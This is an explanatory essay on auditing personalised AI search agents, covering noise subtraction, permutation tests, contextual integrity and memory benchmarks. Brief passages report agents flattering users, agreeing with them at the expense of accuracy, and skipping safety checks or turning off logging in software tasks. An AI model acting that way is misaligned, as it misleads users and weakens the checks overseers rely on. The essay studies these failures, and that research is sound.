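Before AI systems wrote search answers, researchers had worked out how to subtract this kind of noise. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, extended the 2013 audit that used identical control accounts. They paid 200 people with Google accounts to run 80 searches through a proxy, a server that forwarded the requests to Google. Each time a participant searched, the proxy had two automated browsers, each logged in to a fresh account, run the same search at the same moment. It also sent all requests to one fixed Google address, because different data centres can return different results.

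The two control accounts had almost no history, so any difference between their results was noise. On average, a participant's results were 11.7% more likely to differ from a control's than the controls' results were to differ from each other. On Bing, with 100 participants, the figure was 15.8%. The often-quoted 11.7% is what remains after subtracting this noise, so the total share of results that differed was larger.

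In experiments with accounts they had created, Hannák and colleagues also waited 11 minutes between searches, because they had noticed that searching for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters" brought up the clothing chain's shops in Hawaii. In a test with another pair of words, the earlier search changed about three in ten of the next search's results, and the effect disappeared after ten minutes. Without the wait, they would have counted the effect of their own earlier searches as personalisation.

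Most of the differences in the most personalised results reflected location, so the 11.7% is not an estimate of the effect of clicks. To test clicks directly, the researchers set up ten accounts on each search engine and assigned each account a news site. Every account searched for news 24 times a day for 30 days and clicked on its site whenever it appeared in the top ten. Each account's site hardly moved in the rankings. These experiments, run in 2012 and 2013, show little about an agent with stored memories and access to email.

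The noise has changed too. In a pilot test, two identical Google searches returned almost the same links, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998, although the order varied. Grossman and colleagues measured 0.78 for Google's ordinary results in December 2025. Subtracting the noise mattered in 2013, mainly because the order of results varied, and it matters more now that the links themselves vary.

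In a 2018 study, DuckDuckGo attributed the variation in 87 people's Google results to personalisation, and Google disagreed. The variation alone can't show who was right, because people will get different results if Google is testing two rankings or if their requests reach different data centres, even if Google knows nothing about them. Using a private window removes some of the personal data but not this noise. Measuring the noise so that it can be subtracted requires a second search in the same kind of window.

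Political topics make it harder to tell personalisation from run-to-run variation. Hannák and colleagues found that results for political searches were the most personalised and also changed more than average from day to day. A study that searches for gun control and immigration, as DuckDuckGo's did, will therefore find plenty of both kinds of variation.

*You can't see what you can't see* (Lai and Luczak-Roesch, 2019) describes a study by Salehi and colleagues in which personalised and unpersonalised searches had only 53% of their results in common. The raw difference of 47% is four times the figure from Hannák and colleagues. But Salehi's team removed the personalisation with Startpage, a privacy search service, and Tor, which hides where a request comes from, so the 47% may include effects of location as well as noise.

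### Excess divergence

An auditor can make the same subtraction with repeated runs of an agent. Let $\bar d_{AR}$ be the average distance between an audited run and a reference run. Let $\bar d_{AA}$ be the average distance between two audited runs, and $\bar d_{RR}$ the average between two reference runs. The excess divergence is

$$E = \bar d_{AR} - \frac{\bar d_{AA} + \bar d_{RR}}{2}$$

Suppose the auditor runs the melatonin question four times with the click history (the audited runs) and four times without it (the reference runs). The average distance across the 16 pairs of one audited and one reference run is 0.72. The average is 0.60 across the six pairs of audited runs and 0.50 across the six pairs of reference runs. The excess is 0.72 − (0.60 + 0.50)/2, or 0.17. These averages leave out comparisons of a run with itself, because those distances are always zero and would inflate the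 excess.

If the click history has no effect, the excess averages zero over many audits. In a single audit it will be slightly above or below zero by chance, so a small negative value isn't a mistake.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use the same calculation, with similarities instead of distances, to measure the effect of switching to another company's engine. This effect, which they call the engine penalty, averaged 0.174 with the Jaccard index. That is a rough guide to the scale of the invented 0.17, though their lists contained the items in the answers, not the sources. Switching between Germany and the United States had a much smaller effect, between 0.006 and 0.039 on the RBO scale.

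The formula uses the variation in both arms because personal data can make an agent's answers more or less consistent. In the example, subtracting only the reference runs' variation would give 0.22, and subtracting only the audited runs' variation would give 0.12. Hannák and colleagues subtracted only the variation between control accounts. If Google's results for established users were noisier than those for fresh accounts, their method would have counted some of that noise as personalisation.

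Figures from Grossman and colleagues show how the second arm can affect a conclusion. They collected results for 100 queries from one researcher's signed-in browser and, at the same time, through an automated service. For AI Overviews, the RBO between signed-in and automated results was 0.67, the same as between two automated collections, so they concluded that the automated results were representative of what real users see. But the two signed-in collections agreed more closely with each other, at 0.73. Using only the automated arm as the baseline gives an excess of zero, while using both arms gives (0.73 + 0.67)/2 − 0.67, or 0.03. The two-arm calculation for Google's ordinary results gives 0.06. Both two-arm figures are small, and the difference may come from location, since the automated collections used two cities.

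A positive excess shows that something differed between the arms, but not necessarily the personal data. Grossman and colleagues also made tiny changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. The average RBO between the sources in AI Overviews was 0.49, compared with 0.69 when the wording stayed the same. That gap of 0.20 is larger than the excess in the melatonin example. An auditor who corrected the user's spelling before sending the question to the reference agent could easily mistake the effect of the correction for personalisation.

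### The permutation test

An excess of 0.17 from eight runs could still be due to chance. To check this with a permutation test, the auditor keeps the eight lists of sources, reassigns the labels "audited" and "reference" in every possible way, and calculates the excess each time. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the excess is at least as large as the original one. A small p-value means that an excess this large would rarely arise if the click history made no difference.

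The test also works for outcomes. Say the four audited runs cite 2, 2, 1 and 2 shop blogs, and the four reference runs cite 0, 1, 0 and 0. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight runs to call audited. Only two of them give the audited group a total of seven or more shop blogs, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.03. This counts only differences in the expected direction, where the user's history increases the number of shop blogs. If a decrease would have interested the auditor just as much, two more arrangements count, and the p-value is 4/70, or 0.06. Only the first p-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the auditor has to decide whether to count one direction or both before seeing the data.

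With few runs, the p-value can't be small however different the lists are. Three runs per arm can be labeled in 20 ways. Swapping the two labels throughout doesn't change the excess divergence, so at least two of the 20 labelings, the original and its swap, always give the observed value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

| Runs per arm | Arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
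|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

An auditor who runs each agent three times therefore can't reach the 0.05 level with this test, even if the two agents share no sources. Five runs per agent is a sensible minimum for a single session.

The test assumes that, if the history had no effect, any run could equally well have carried either label. Starting the runs in simultaneous pairs makes this true within each pair. If conditions may have changed between pairs, the auditor should swap labels only within each pair. This leaves fewer arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, with five pairs and 0.03 with six. When all the runs fall within a few minutes, the auditor can probably shuffle the labels across all of them. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected most sets of 50 runs in under 12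 minutes and found no link between the time separating two runs and the similarity of their answers.

The paper used a form of this test. Switching country had an effect of more than 0.10 on the RBO scale in 42 of 600 combinations of prompt and engine. When the country labels were shuffled 200 times, no combination exceeded 0.10. So the country probably mattered for those 42, even though the average effect was tiny.

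A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the history had no effect. In the earlier example, a shop blog appears in 60% of answers with the history and 40% without it. With eight runs per arm, an exact test at the 0.05 level would detect that difference in only about 7% of audits, so a finding of "no significant difference" would give the user almost no information about whether the history mattered. To detect the difference in 80% of audits, the auditor would need roughly a hundred runs per arm.

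The auditor should therefore report a range of plausible values for the excess along with the p-value. If the range runs from −0.05 to 0.15, the data are consistent with no effect and also with quite a large one. If it runs from −0.01 to 0.02, any effect on the sources is probably small. Martinez recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. With a threshold of 0.05, the auditor could report that the first result was inconclusive and that the second agent passed.

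### Testing many sessions

Most audits are about an agent's general behaviour, so the auditor needs sessions from many users. Pooling them also makes the test much more sensitive. The auditor calculates the excess for each session, averages the results, and shuffles the labels separately within each session. Each arm needs at least two runs, because a single run gives no measure of variation. With two runs per arm, one session has only six possible arrangements of the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/6. Pooling ten such sessions lowers that minimum to $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 0.00002.

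To describe an agent on a fixed budget, it's usually better to test more sessions with fewer runs each. But a user who wants to know about one answer needs many runs of the question that produced it.

Runs of one question are not independent evidence about other questions. An auditor who runs the melatonin session fifty times and a search for running shoes fifty times has still tested only two sessions, however precisely each is measured. Martinez warns that treating every run as independent understates the uncertainty. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues avoid this by calculating their margins of error from repeated samples of prompts.

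When the auditor pools an outcome such as the number of shop blogs, opposite effects on different users can cancel out, as they did in the experiment on X by Morosini and colleagues. Excess divergence doesn't cancel because it counts any change in the sources, whatever the direction. The auditor can use it to find out whether the history matters, and then use outcomes to find out how.

Testing sessions one by one also risks false alarms. Among 200 sessions in which the history has no effect, a cut-off of 0.05 will flag about ten by chance. The simplest correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025. According to the table, reaching that level takes at least eight runs per arm, and with eight the difference must be extreme. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sessions to, say, one in ten.

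The same problem arises when an auditor tries several measures on one session. Pages, domains, two versions of RBO, the number of shops and the price give six chances to find a difference. The auditor should name one main measure beforehand and label the others as exploratory.

Flagged sessions also tend to look worse than they are, because some exceeded the cut-off partly by chance. It is worth rerunning each one from scratch and reporting only the excess from the new runs. If the melatonin session had an excess of 0.17 the first time and 0.08 the second, the second figure is the fairer estimate.

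### When the sources change but the answer doesn't

An agent could tell the user in both runs that melatonin helps people fall asleep a few minutes sooner, but cite different pages in each. The auditor can therefore calculate separate excess divergences for the sources and the answer, to check whether the click history changed either one. The distance between two answers might depend on which products the agent recommends, which one it puts first, or whether it answers yes or no.

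Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had a language model extract the items listed in each answer, in order. Two people checked 180 of these lists and found errors in about 1%. Two answers to the same prompt from the same engine had different first items 32% of the time. Answers that shared more source domains were only slightly more alike, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.11. On ChatGPT, two answers with the same search query and the same cited domains had an average RBO of 0.82. When the query was the same but the cited domains differed, the average was 0.77. The cited domains therefore explained little of the variation in ChatGPT's answers, although an engine may also read pages it doesn't cite.

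Grossman and colleagues found a much closer link. When they made small changes to the queries, the similarity of the sources correlated with the similarity of the answers' wording, at 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. One likely reason is that they compared different queries with each other. A simple factual query may have stable sources and a stable answer, while a vague one has neither, which would produce a correlation even if the sources don't affect the answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues removed such differences by comparing only answers to the same prompt. This is closer to what an auditor does, so a change in sources is weak evidence of a change in the answer.

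In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether each document mattered to a small search agent that answered questions from Wikipedia. They deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the session from that point at temperature 0. They then checked whether the answer got worse, whether the next search found fewer relevant documents, and whether the agent needed more steps. Over 23,322 deletions, the median change on each of the three measures was zero.

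Some documents did matter, often because they led the agent to the answer rather than containing it. In one case, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for Lingle and found her party in another document. The first passage wasn't enough to answer the question, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whom to look up. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence and put their share at 36% of everything the agent read.

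In the melatonin session, a shop blog could change the subject of the answer without being cited. If the agent reads about slow-release tablets on the blog, it may search for them next and end up citing only medical journals. An auditor who compared only the types of source would then conclude that the click history had done no harm. The comparison should therefore include the agent's queries and the pages it opened.

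The 36% is probably too high an estimate of how many documents an agent needs. Deleting a document slightly improved the answers on average, so the deletions that helped made up for those that hurt. Removing any passage changes the text the model reads, and that alone can change what the agent does next. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that temperature 0 doesn't make the model fully deterministic, but they attribute every later difference to the deleted document. An auditor who tests a shop blog this way needs to compare the results with unchanged reruns, as when testing a single stage, and with reruns where an unrelated page is deleted.

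## When personalisation is legitimate

In the melatonin session, the user's clicks may add two shop blogs to the results, and a stored memory that they work nights may add two trials on shift workers. The excess divergence includes both changes, so the auditor needs another way to tell which ones helped the user.

Legitimate personalisation is a use of personal data that passes three tests:

- Relevance: the data bears on the request, because it affects which answer would best meet what the user asked for.
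- Constraint: using the data doesn't defeat a limit that the user stated.
- Acceptance: the user has accepted the use of that data for that purpose.

Using the night shifts to personalise results passes all three tests if the user mentioned them to get better advice about sleep. Using the clicks fails the relevance test, because the blogs the user has browsed have no bearing on what melatonin trials found.

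The same personal data can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next. Suppose a user belongs to a trade union and lets the agent use this fact when it looks for news and advice. If they ask what legal help their union offers, the agent needs to know which union they belong to. If they ask whether minimum wages reduce employment, the agent might put the union's own research first. The user has accepted this use without setting limits, but their membership doesn't affect what minimum wages do. The auditor therefore has to judge relevance separately for each request.

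A relevant and accepted preference can still conflict with what the user has just said. Suppose a user has asked the agent to remember that they like the quiet coach, and now asks for the cheapest train to York. If the agent recommends a £48 ticket in the quiet coach over a £31 ticket, it fails the constraint test. It would pass if it recommended the £31 ticket and mentioned that a quiet seat costs £17 more.

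The emails about a bad knee are a harder case. The knee affects which running shoes the user should buy, and a cushioned pair at £90 is within the user's £100 limit. But if the user connected their email only so that the agent could track parcels, an agent that uses the emails to choose shoes fails the acceptance test, even if the user would be grateful for the shoes. The agent can pass by first asking whether it may check the emails for anything that affects the choice. It doesn't need to ask about a saved peanut allergy before suggesting a recipe, since people save allergies for that purpose. An agent would also fail the test if it used the inbox to estimate the user's wealth and then recommended more expensive shoes.

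### Contextual integrity

Acceptance is more specific than the consent websites usually obtain, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. She stated an early version of the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

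In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Sharing information respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, friendship or education. Someone may freely tell a friend about their troubled marriage, but the friend breaks a norm by passing on the details.

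A complete norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it is shared. Nissenbaum calls the condition a transmission principle. Consent is one such principle, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal obligation. The table applies the five parameters to the bad knee.

| Parameter | The physiotherapist's email | The agent's search for shoes |
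|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The physiotherapist | The user's email account |
| Recipient | The user | The agent, and any search engine or shop that receives its query |
| Information type | Medical | Medical |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | A setting that connects email to the agent |

The information is the same, but the sender, the recipient and the condition have changed. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as a violation on its face, though further reasons can justify it. Whether it is justified depends on the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for instance, protects healthcare itself as well as the patient's feelings, because patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away.

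The five parameters can miss a new use of data by a company that already holds it. If one company runs both the email service and the shopping agent, it can argue that the information about the knee has reached no new recipient. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged adding a parameter for how data is used. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can acquire data by buying the company that has it. For the same reason, the acceptance test applies to each use.

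Better privacy notices won't solve the problem either. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that notice and consent wrongly assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Someone who ticked a box while setting up an agent could hardly foresee that it would read emails from their physiotherapist before recommending shoes. An auditor should therefore count a use as accepted only if the user supplied the information for that purpose or agreed after seeing a concrete example of the use.

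Accepting the use of some data doesn't mean accepting the use of everything an agent can infer from it. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy don't change when someone works it out from shopping. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the purchase records, they may also hold the inference. There may even be a case for protecting records of vitamin and toiletry purchases more strictly, because they can reveal a pregnancy.

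The theory gives much less guidance about clicks. Nissenbaum concedes that raw data such as mouse clicks seem to have no meaning by themselves and so fall entirely outside its norms. Society has no settled expectations about who may know that someone clicked on the third link, as it does about who may know of a pregnancy. For clicks, the auditor therefore has to rely mostly on what the user has agreed to.

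### What an agent loses without personal data

When people make a request, they leave out what they think the listener already knows. Someone who uses the same agent every day would find it tiresome to keep repeating their diet, budget and city. This would most burden people who differ from the typical user the agent assumes.

In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a user's preferences can make. They invented ten users with twelve preferences each, such as travelling by car. A model playing each user then carried out tasks on test versions of a web shop, a discussion forum and a map site, which produced 120 recordings. Agents based on six models attempted 480 new tasks that depended on one or two of those preferences without stating them. For example, an agent might have to find out how long a journey takes without being told whether the user drives or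 cycles.

In different conditions, the agents had no information about the user, the user's complete profile, or only the preference that the task required. In another condition, the software retrieved two of the user's recordings and a small model inferred the preference from them. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Model | No profile | Inferred from recordings | Full profile | Only the correct preference |
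|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.2% | 15.0% | 56.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 12.7% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.9% | 11.7% | 41.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 9.0% | 11.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.3% | 10.4% | 25.2% | 40.8% |

Without a profile, every agent failed at least nine tasks in ten. Shin and colleagues designed the tasks to have this effect, checking by hand that each one was incomplete without the user's history. So the results don't show how often real requests are incomplete, and in everyday use an agent could ask whether the user drives. But when a request leaves something out, personal data can turn a useless answer into a good one.

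The last two columns also support the relevance test. The full profile contained the preference the task required and others it didn't. Removing the unneeded preferences raised the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. So even someone who doesn't care about privacy and only wants good answers has a reason to want the agent to use less of their profile.

The agents gained much less from preferences they had to infer from behaviour. The recordings did contain the evidence, since two people who watched 60 of them identified the preference about 86% of the time on average. The software retrieved the right kind of recording for 72% of the tasks, but the agents then often misread the preference or failed to carry out the task. For example, a shopper might filter products by a feature, and the agent would conclude that the shopper liked to sort by price.

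An intent-only agent's answer is therefore a point of comparison, not an ideal. An auditor who treated it as the correct answer would penalise the deployed agent every time it took a user's allergy into account.

### Memories in the wrong place

Several experiments from 2026 show how often agents use personal data that is irrelevant to the request. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with no memory and with four memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine. Most memory systems retrieve the memories closest in meaning to the request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that a memory can be close in meaning and still not belong in the answer, much the same distinction as in the relevance test.

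In 200 of the test cases, a stored belief gave the agent a reason to agree with the user when it should have been objective. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how badly the agent had failed. On average, the agents failed in 19.3% of cases without memory and in about 38% to 45% with it, depending on the memory system. Failure rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 went from 2.5% without memory to about 8% with it, while Qwen-3-8B went from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%.

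Another 105 cases tested agents that operate software. For instance, an agent might skip safety checks or turn off logging in a work task because the user is impatient in everyday life. The failure rate averaged 39% without memory and between 61% and 76% with it. An auditor who had tested only the agents with memory would have blamed memory for all of the failures.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of misuse with 1,700 questions about 20 users, whose profiles came from a collection of long conversations. About half the questions tested whether the agent kept repeating the same facts about the user. The rest tested whether it brought those facts into unrelated answers, or agreed with the user at the expense of accuracy. The study tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and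 61.1% relative to the same model without it.

The memory systems with the best recall also tended to overuse what they retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.9 on a separate test of recall, while plain retrieval of past conversations scored 48.7. On OP-Bench, MemOS scored 41.9 and plain retrieval scored 56.0. Looking for a cause, Hu and colleagues found that the models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The memory systems also returned memories when none were relevant.

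OP-Bench favours the agent without memory, while AdaptArena favours the agent with it. An agent that knows nothing about the user can't bring the user's hobbies into an unrelated answer, so GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 on unrelated questions, compared with 38.0 when it used one of the memory systems. The OP-Bench questions and AdaptArena tasks are artificial, and neither set shows whether personal data does more good or harm in ordinary use. Together they show that the same agent can do good or harm with personal data, depending on the request.

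Memory can also narrow the range of answers. In *MemBubble* (2026), Tan, Sun and colleagues took preferences from real chatbot conversations and wrote 1,000 open-ended questions about the same subjects in different situations. If a user had said they write one kind of web function in Python, a question might ask which programming language to use for another task. Six models answered each question ten times with no memory and ten times with each of five memory systems. A judge model then grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user.

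From the share $p_j$ of the ten answers in each group, the researchers calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If an agent recommends Python four times, JavaScript three times, Go twice and Rust once, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If it recommends Python nine times and Go once, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it recommends Python every time, the entropy is zero.

On average, memory reduced the entropy by 34.1%. All ten answers fell into one group for about 6% of the questions without memory and about 34% with it. Telling the models to give diverse responses had little effect. But when they received the user's entire conversation history instead of the extracted memories, the answers stayed about as varied as with no memory. So the narrowing seems to come largely from how memory systems select and condense what users say, which can easily turn a remark about one project into a rule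 for all of them.

Whether the narrowing is harmful depends on the user. Someone who writes everything in Python may want Python again, and Tan and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a stored preference applied to a given question. They also used only questions that had drawn varied answers in a trial without memory, so the effect on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

Better filtering may prevent some of this misuse. *Beyond Similarity* proposes a small filter that checks each memory against the request before the memory reaches the model. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, 27.0% of answers drew on memories from an unrelated part of the user's life without the filter, and 3.5% did with it. The score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. However, the filters Hu and colleagues tried helped only a little and often made useful personalisation worse.

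### Separating help from misuse in an audit

The auditor can separate the two by adding a third run, in which the agent receives the stated request and the preferences that the user has confirmed. The stricter boundary for the reference agent stays as it was, and the new run sits between the reference run and the audited run. Write $c$ for the confirmed preferences and $n$ for an outcome such as the number of shop blogs in the answer. The total effect of the personal data then splits in two:

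$$n(p) - n(\varnothing) = \underbrace{n(c) - n(\varnothing)}_{\text{confirmed preferences}} + \underbrace{n(p) - n(c)}_{\text{all other personal data}}$$

In the melatonin session, the user confirms that they work nights and that the agent may use this for questions about sleep. Suppose the runs then cite the following sources on average.

| Source | Reference run | With confirmed preferences | Audited run |
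|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on shift workers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shop blogs | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The confirmed preference accounts for the trials, and data that the user never confirmed accounts for the shop blogs. Separating the two effects by subtraction works for counts and prices but not for distances between source lists. If adding the night shifts replaces two sources and adding the clicks then replaces the same two again, the distances for the two steps add up to more than the total distance.

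The auditor should ask the user to confirm their preferences before showing any results, because a user who has already seen an answer may confirm whatever explains it. Adding a few false preferences to the list also helps, because a user who confirms those may be ticking every box.

The auditor finds out which of the remaining data brought in the shop blogs by restoring it to the third run one category at a time, starting with the clicks, then the purchases, the connected email, and the agent's stored inferences. Each category should be restored in the form the agent normally uses, because the MemBubble results suggest that a one-line memory and the conversation it came from can affect the answers quite differently.

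Adding any text to a prompt can change what a model does, so the auditor also needs a control for each category. Shin and colleagues used another user's history as a control. When they gave agents the recordings of a user with contradictory preferences, Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, close to its rate without any profile. The gain had therefore come from the content of the original user's history. In the melatonin session, the auditor could swap in the clicks of someone who browses gardening sites. If the shop blogs still appear, the original user's interest in supplements didn't cause them to.

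These runs show which data changed the answer, but someone still has to decide whether the change served the request. The auditor can give judges the request and a pair of answers in random order, without saying which run produced which. The auditor should also delete phrases such as "since you work nights", which would reveal which answer was personalised. The judges then assess how well each answer meets the request and whether either breaks a stated limit. Judges who know nothing about the user will probably mark the trials on shift workers as irrelevant, so they also need the confirmed preferences.

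Only the user can say which answer they prefer and whether they accept how the agent used their data. The auditor first shows them the two answers without labels and asks for their preference, then explains which data produced the difference and asks whether they accept that use. The runner with the bad knee might prefer the cushioned shoes and still object to the agent reading medical emails. A user's preference is also weak evidence that an answer is better. For example, users in an OpenAI trial liked a version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter people.

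### Leaving the judgement to a model

Judges and users are expensive, so an auditor with thousands of sessions may want a language model to do the labelling. ConMem, the method from Zhang and colleagues that compares answers with and without a memory, does this with two separate checks. One model chooses the better answer without being told about the memory. Another sees the memory and both answers, and gives the memory's effect one of four labels:

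- utility, if the agent used the memory accurately and within proper limits
- unnecessary, if the agent brought it in harmlessly where it wasn't needed
- neutral, if it made no material difference
- risk, if it caused harm, for example because the agent confused two people or applied the memory too widely.

The labels from the three test requests are then averaged into a score. Suppose the assistant wrongly remembers that a user is vegetarian, when the vegetarian was a colleague. The memory gains 1 point if it appears to improve the answer to the request where it should help. It loses 1.5 points, for the label "risk", if the assistant then refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday. The unrelated request adds nothing, so the average is −0.17 and the assistant discards the memory. But if the model fails to label the steakhouse answer a risk, the average is +0.33 and the assistant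 keeps the memory. Mistakes like this were common in the paper's own tests, where a memory's apparent usefulness outweighed risks that the model had failed to detect.

Zhang and colleagues compared ConMem's decisions with those of users, who had said whether they wanted an assistant to store each of 1,079 memories. The decisions matched 75.2% of the time. A rule that kept every memory would have matched 72.2% of the time, but this small difference understates ConMem's usefulness, because ConMem rejected 39% of the memories that users didn't want and the rule would have rejected none. ConMem did worst on the kind of error that matters most for the relevance test. It rejected only four of the 31 memories that users rejected because the assistant would apply them in the wrong context.

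In the main experiment, the same model wrote the test requests, the answers and the labels. A model that tends to mention someone's hobby in an unrelated answer will probably also label that mention as useful. Another model, GPT-5.6-sol, raised the agreement to 77.9%, still not much better than keeping everything. An auditor can reasonably use such labels to decide which sessions people should review first. Before publishing rates based on the labels, the auditor should have people check a sample of sessions with each label, including "utility".

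### Whether clicks show what people want

The user in the melatonin session might say that they like the supplement blogs and want to see more of them. In that case, the clicks revealed a preference that the user endorses. People who design ranking systems often assume that clicks reveal such preferences, and the assumption has some merit.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended trusting people's own judgement of what is good for them. In an interview that 404 Media quoted, he said that when people find something valuable and an observer thinks it is bad, usually "they're right and you're wrong", and the observer just hasn't understood yet why it helps. He was talking about people who use AI for social purposes, such as preparing for a difficult conversation with a partner. This is a good argument against designers who think they know best, but it concerns what people think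 is valuable, and a click doesn't show whether the person thought so.

The product recommender in *IncVNM* (2026) infers preferences more directly. It assumes that a shopper clicks first on the product that interests them most, then returns to the list for the next most interesting, so earlier clicks are stronger evidence. This is plausible when someone looks over the whole list before choosing, but a shopper who works down the page from the top would seem to prefer whatever the system had ranked first.

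Clicks can also reveal interests that people forget to mention. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. But their full set of stated interests overlapped little with their most-clicked categories (average Jaccard index 0.23). The paper concludes that stated preferences identify people's main interests but miss much of the variety in what they read. An agent that relied only on confirmed preferences might serve readers' main interests well and neglect their other interests.

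One objection, raised in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), is that clicks partly reflect which items a system showed. Most click records don't come from tests like those at the website Upworthy, which avoided this problem by randomly assigning headlines to the same article and image, so that a difference in clicks reflected only the wording.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) raise a deeper objection that would apply even if systems showed everything to everyone. A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away, and even a well-meaning host can't tell which from the eating alone. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

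Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and takes the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the thoughtful self still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. On average the user wants $1/(1-q)$ items but consumes

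$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, the user wants 5 items and consumes 14. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, raising $p$ to 0.95, the user still wants 5 items but consumes 24. If the platform instead makes its content more worthwhile, so that the user wants 15 items, they also consume 24. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these changes apart. Suppose each wanted item is worth 5 points to the user, and every item consumed, wanted or not, takes time worth 1 point. The user's net benefit starts at 11 points, falls to 1 if the content becomes more compulsive, and rises to 51 if it becomes more worthwhile.

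Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the problem they describe can arise without greed. They don't conclude that platforms should ignore behaviour. If the impulsive self played no part, longer sessions would mean happier users.

A version of the model in which users choose from a list is closer to a retrieval agent. The user looks through the options and immediately takes the first one that appeals to the impulsive self. If each option has a 10% chance of appealing to it, the user chooses on impulse 27% of the time with three options and 65% of the time with ten. By this reasoning, a click on a long page of results is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a click on a short one.

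The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers can check. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users and testing whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction. Where the two rise together, a platform can safely learn from behaviour. The answer probably differs by subject, as it did on Twitter between political and other tweets.

An auditor can run a small version of this check. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and recorded what they engaged with. Participants then divided ten coins among the posts by how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers looked for people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it one coin or none. The auditor could ask the user in the melatonin session to divide ten coins among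 shop blogs, news articles, guidelines and trials. If the blogs get most of the coins, the clicks were a fair guide to the user's taste. Even then, the agent should have answered this request from the trials, because the user asked about the evidence.

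## What a difference between the runs shows

Suppose the audited runs of the melatonin session cite two shop blogs on average and the reference runs cite none. The auditor would like to report that the user's clicks pulled the agent away from the question. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The audited and reference runs differ only in the personal data.
2. The divergence between them exceeds run-to-run variation.
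3. Engagement data caused the excess, and the user's other personal data did not.
4. The change does not serve the stated request.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the personal data changed the result. The auditor needs all four premises to show that engagement data pulled the agent away from the request.

### Premise 1: only the personal data differs

Deleting a click history also shortens the prompt, and that alone may affect the answer. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in a drug trial on mice. If the scientist handles only the mice that get the drug, the handling may explain why the two groups fare differently.

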